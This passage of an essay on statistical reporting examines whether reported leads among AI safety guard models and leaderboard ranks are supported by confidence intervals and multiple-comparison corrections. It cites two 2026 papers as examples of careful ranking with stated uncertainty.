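Na reports no interval for the 0.17-point lead in F1, but the sample-size formulas give a rough idea of the uncertainty. If two guards disagree on 10% of 10,000 items, the 95% margin for a difference in accuracy is about ±0.6 points. The margin for F1 would be somewhat different, but probably not small enough to support the lead. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 0.17-point difference in accuracy with 80% power would take about 270,000 items.

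Two other guards in the same table are also close. SmolGuard-2B, another of Na's guards that gives a verdict without reasoning, averages 76.69, and the original GuardReasoner-VL averages 76.56. All four are within 0.75 points of one another. The table's seven guards form 21 pairs, and the margin corrected for that many comparisons, under the same assumptions, is almost 1 point, so any of the four could be first.

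Na's practical argument holds even if ResponseGuard is slightly worse, because it is about 150 times faster, so the equivalence margin matters only on the side where ResponseGuard is worse. With a margin of error of 0.6 points, a lead of 0.17 would rule out ResponseGuard being more than about half a point worse on this mix of datasets. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a response guard doesn't need reasoning here than that ResponseGuard outperforms Eco.

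The GuardRate leaderboard gives readers less information for judging differences between models. HiveTrace states on the methodology page that the metrics are point estimates and that small differences in rank may not be significant. The warning is fair, but HiveTrace also states that it publishes no confidence intervals or sample sizes, so readers cannot tell which differences are too small to be significant.

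This is harder to judge by eye because GuardRate uses a geometric mean, which responds to relative changes in each group's score. If each group score were a simple proportion of 100 items, a score of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 3% of its value, and a score of 0.3 about 15%. The weak group would then add about 20 times as much variance to the final score as the strong one. HiveTrace could fix this by bootstrapping the whole calculation, from items to final score, and publishing corrected intervals for the differences.

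Large tests, by contrast, can produce narrow rank intervals that apply only to their particular mix of data. The 14-guard test by Harsh and colleagues has about 43,000 harmful items. With that many, a 2-point gap in recall would be supported even after correction for all 91 pairs, as long as the two guards disagree on no more than a fifth of the items, and rank intervals would be narrow. But Qwen3Guard drops from first to sixth when the four datasets have equal weight.

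### Two models of careful reporting

Two recent papers on other uses of language models show how to report a ranking with its uncertainty. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) compared models' advice on 3,023 personal dilemmas with the advice of panels on a Danish radio programme. They used 10,000 bootstrap draws to calculate an interval for each model's score, then tested each model against the one ranked just below it, with Holm's correction for the four tests.

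| Model | Agreement score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 | 0.559 to 0.576 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 | 0.513 to 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 | 0.513 to 0.529 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 | 0.506 to 0.525 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 | 0.475 to 0.493 |

The reported ranking has one clear leader, three models that the test cannot separate, and one model clearly in last place. The corrected p-values for the two pairs in the middle were 0.12 and 0.29.

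Kostiuk and colleagues tested only neighbours in the ranking, so they did not compare Gemma with Gemini, the widest gap in the middle group. They also could not know which models would be neighbours until they saw the scores, so the correction should cover all ten pairs. Correcting for all ten would not change the result, since the p-values for the first and last gaps are below 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰.

The middle group looks like the one in *OSGuard*, but the evidence is different. Kostiuk and colleagues give paired intervals for the first and last gaps, with margins of about 0.01. If the margins in the middle are similar, no two of those three models differ by more than about 0.02, and someone who considers that difference unimportant could call them tied. *OSGuard* has about a tenth as many items, so differences of 9 points or more remain possible there.

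*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) used far less data and drew weaker conclusions. It tested how often a model's verdict on a legal case changes when the question names a different legal authority, such as another article of a treaty. Six models judged the same 30 cases from each of two courts, giving 15 pairs of models per court. For each pair, the paper lists the number of cases that separate the two models and the exact McNemar p-value.

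Two of the 15 pairs had a p-value below 0.05 for the European Court of Human Rights, and five did for the US Supreme Court. Only one pair in the study passed the Bonferroni limit of 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. That pair was Legal-Δ-14B and Qwen3-14B on the Supreme Court cases, where Legal-Δ-14B changed its verdict in 12 cases in which Qwen3-14B did not, and the reverse never happened. The next strongest pair differed in nine cases, all in the same direction, and its p-value of 0.0039 also narrowly misses Holm's next limit of 0.0036.

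These results barely narrow the ranking. On the Supreme Court cases, Legal-Δ-14B could rank anywhere from first to fifth in sensitivity to the named authority, and Qwen3-14B anywhere from second to sixth. The other four models could have any rank. A table sorted by the observed rates, which range from 30% to 70%, would make the ranking look much more certain.

Sadhu and colleagues say most of their rankings are not statistically distinguishable at this sample size and treat them as secondary. Their main conclusion is that models name the right authority far more consistently than their verdicts depend on it. This conclusion compares two behaviors within each model, so it does not require ranking the models.
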